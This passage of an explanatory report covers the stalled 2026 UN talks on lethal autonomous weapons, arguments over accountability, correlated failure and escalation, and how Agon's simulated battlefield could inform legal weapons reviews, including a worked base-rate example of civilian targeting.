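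The talks made some progress in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of the year. He asked the November review conference for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

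The conference ended on 21 November, two days before the government announced its investment in Agon. Countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that some would see the glass as half empty.

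*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker during the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty. At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an agreement that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. The countries also left open whether the eventual agreement would be legally binding.

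Votes in the UN General Assembly show much wider support for action, because no country has a veto there:

- In November 2024, the Assembly's disarmament committee passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions.
- In November 2025, the vote was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.
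- In 2026, 163 countries voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

These resolutions are not binding, and a country can vote for more talks without supporting a treaty. The 2025 resolution, for example, called for work on the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

Løvold argues that countries that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Britain joined both treaties, but Russia, China and the United States joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict what Agon's British and European customers buy without restricting Russia. Supporters would reply that such treaties can still discourage other countries from using a weapon, while critics would say Britain might give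 up a defence that its likely opponent keeps.

### Objections to weapons that select their own targets

Critics fear that nobody will be accountable for a wrongful attack, because the operator did not choose the target, the developer did not launch the weapon, and a court cannot punish a machine. Defenders reply that the law already makes the state responsible for its armed forces, and that commanders must take precautions whatever equipment they use. Sari and Evans consider a hypothetical commander who relied on an AI system in an attack that killed an excessive number of civilians. They conclude that the commander almost certainly broke the law by not taking enough precautions.

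This reply is convincing when the commander ignored a warning or failed to make an obvious check. It is weaker when the error was hidden in the model and everyone acted reasonably. The state may then owe compensation, but a criminal conviction usually requires proof of what a person knew or intended. Good test records could help, because if a simulated test had revealed the error, investigators could ask who saw the result and why the weapon was still in use.

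Unpredictability is a more technical problem. Even the ministry accepts, in its description of autonomous systems, that their individual actions may not be predictable. It responds that extensive testing can show how well a system performs overall, even if nobody can explain each decision. Human soldiers are unpredictable too, especially when they are tired or afraid, and a machine that makes fewer mistakes could save civilian lives.

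Weapons can't be judged by their average error rate alone, because machines that share a model can all fail at the same time. Suppose 100 human gunners each misidentify 2% of aircraft, for unrelated reasons. If each fires once, they make about two mistakes in total. Now suppose 100 interceptors share a model that fails only in an unusual kind of light, which occurs 1% of the time. They make half as many mistakes on average, but all 100 interceptors can fail within the same few minutes. An enemy who discovered the weakness could also create those conditions on purpose.

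Conflicts could escalate faster if both sides use such systems. If one side's drones mistake a patrol for an attack and fire, the other side's drones may return fire before any commander understands what has happened. The 2025 UN resolution lists miscalculation and escalation among its concerns. The ministry's leaders, however, argue that Britain will lose its advantage unless it adopts AI faster than its adversaries. A reliable defence against drones could also give leaders more time, because they would have less reason to strike first.

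Both effects are possible, and there is little direct evidence about which is stronger. Activists say combatants have, in a few cases, already deployed armed drones that can strike targets independently, but the Associated Press reports that widespread deployment has not begun. The ministry has promised to assess how AI changes the risks and opportunities of deterrence. Purely defensive interceptors with strict limits on where they can fire seem less likely to cause escalation than autonomous weapons that can attack across a border.

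Autonomous weapons might also make governments more willing to use force, since they would risk fewer of their own soldiers. Defenders answer that this is also true of cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, and that protecting soldiers is a good reason to buy a weapon. But a remotely piloted drone needs a trained crew, while autonomy could let a few people in a government or an armed group launch hundreds of drones.

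Better testing can help with some of these objections by reducing unpredictable failures and providing evidence for assigning blame. It does much less about the willingness to use force, and more reliable weapons might even make leaders more willing to use them.

### What a simulated battlefield could add to a legal review

Agon's arena could give reviewers evidence that live trials can't safely provide. Testers can't send real civilians past a target to see whether a munition breaks off its attack, but a simulator can repeat that scene thousands of times with different light, weather and movement. Reviewers could find the conditions in which the weapon becomes unreliable and recommend limits on its use. They could also rerun the scenes after every software update. UKTN reported that Agon intends government evaluators to use the arena.

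The same test result can support different legal conclusions in different places. Suppose that a munition correctly identifies 95% of military lorries and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for military ones. The table shows what it would select in two areas:

| Lorries in the area | Military lorries selected | Civilian lorries selected | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 military, 100 civilian | 95 | 1 | About 1% |
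| 10 military, 990 civilian | 9.5 | 9.9 | About 51% |

In the second area, more than half of the selected targets would be civilian, even though the munition's accuracy had not changed. A reviewer might accept the weapon for use against an isolated military convoy but not for a search along a busy road. To set that limit, the reviewer needs to know how many civilians are likely to be present in the real operation. The result also depends on whether the simulated lorries look enough like real ones, so the ministry would still need live evidence.

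Proportionality is harder to test because it requires a value judgement. In reinforcement learning, developers have to give civilian harm a numerical penalty, as with the friendly aircraft in the interceptor example, but the law sets no fixed ratio between civilian lives and military advantage. The same expected harm might be excessive in an attack on one parked vehicle but not in an attack on a missile launcher that is about to fire on a city. A commander has to decide whether the harm that a simulator estimates would be excessive.

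A weapon could therefore pass every test in Agon's arena and still be unlawful to use in a particular attack. Agon could make its tests more useful by asking military lawyers, before it builds the scenarios, which scenes and measurements they need. Sari and Evans recommend such early contact between the ministry and industry because developers can correct a legal problem more cheaply before they train the weapon.
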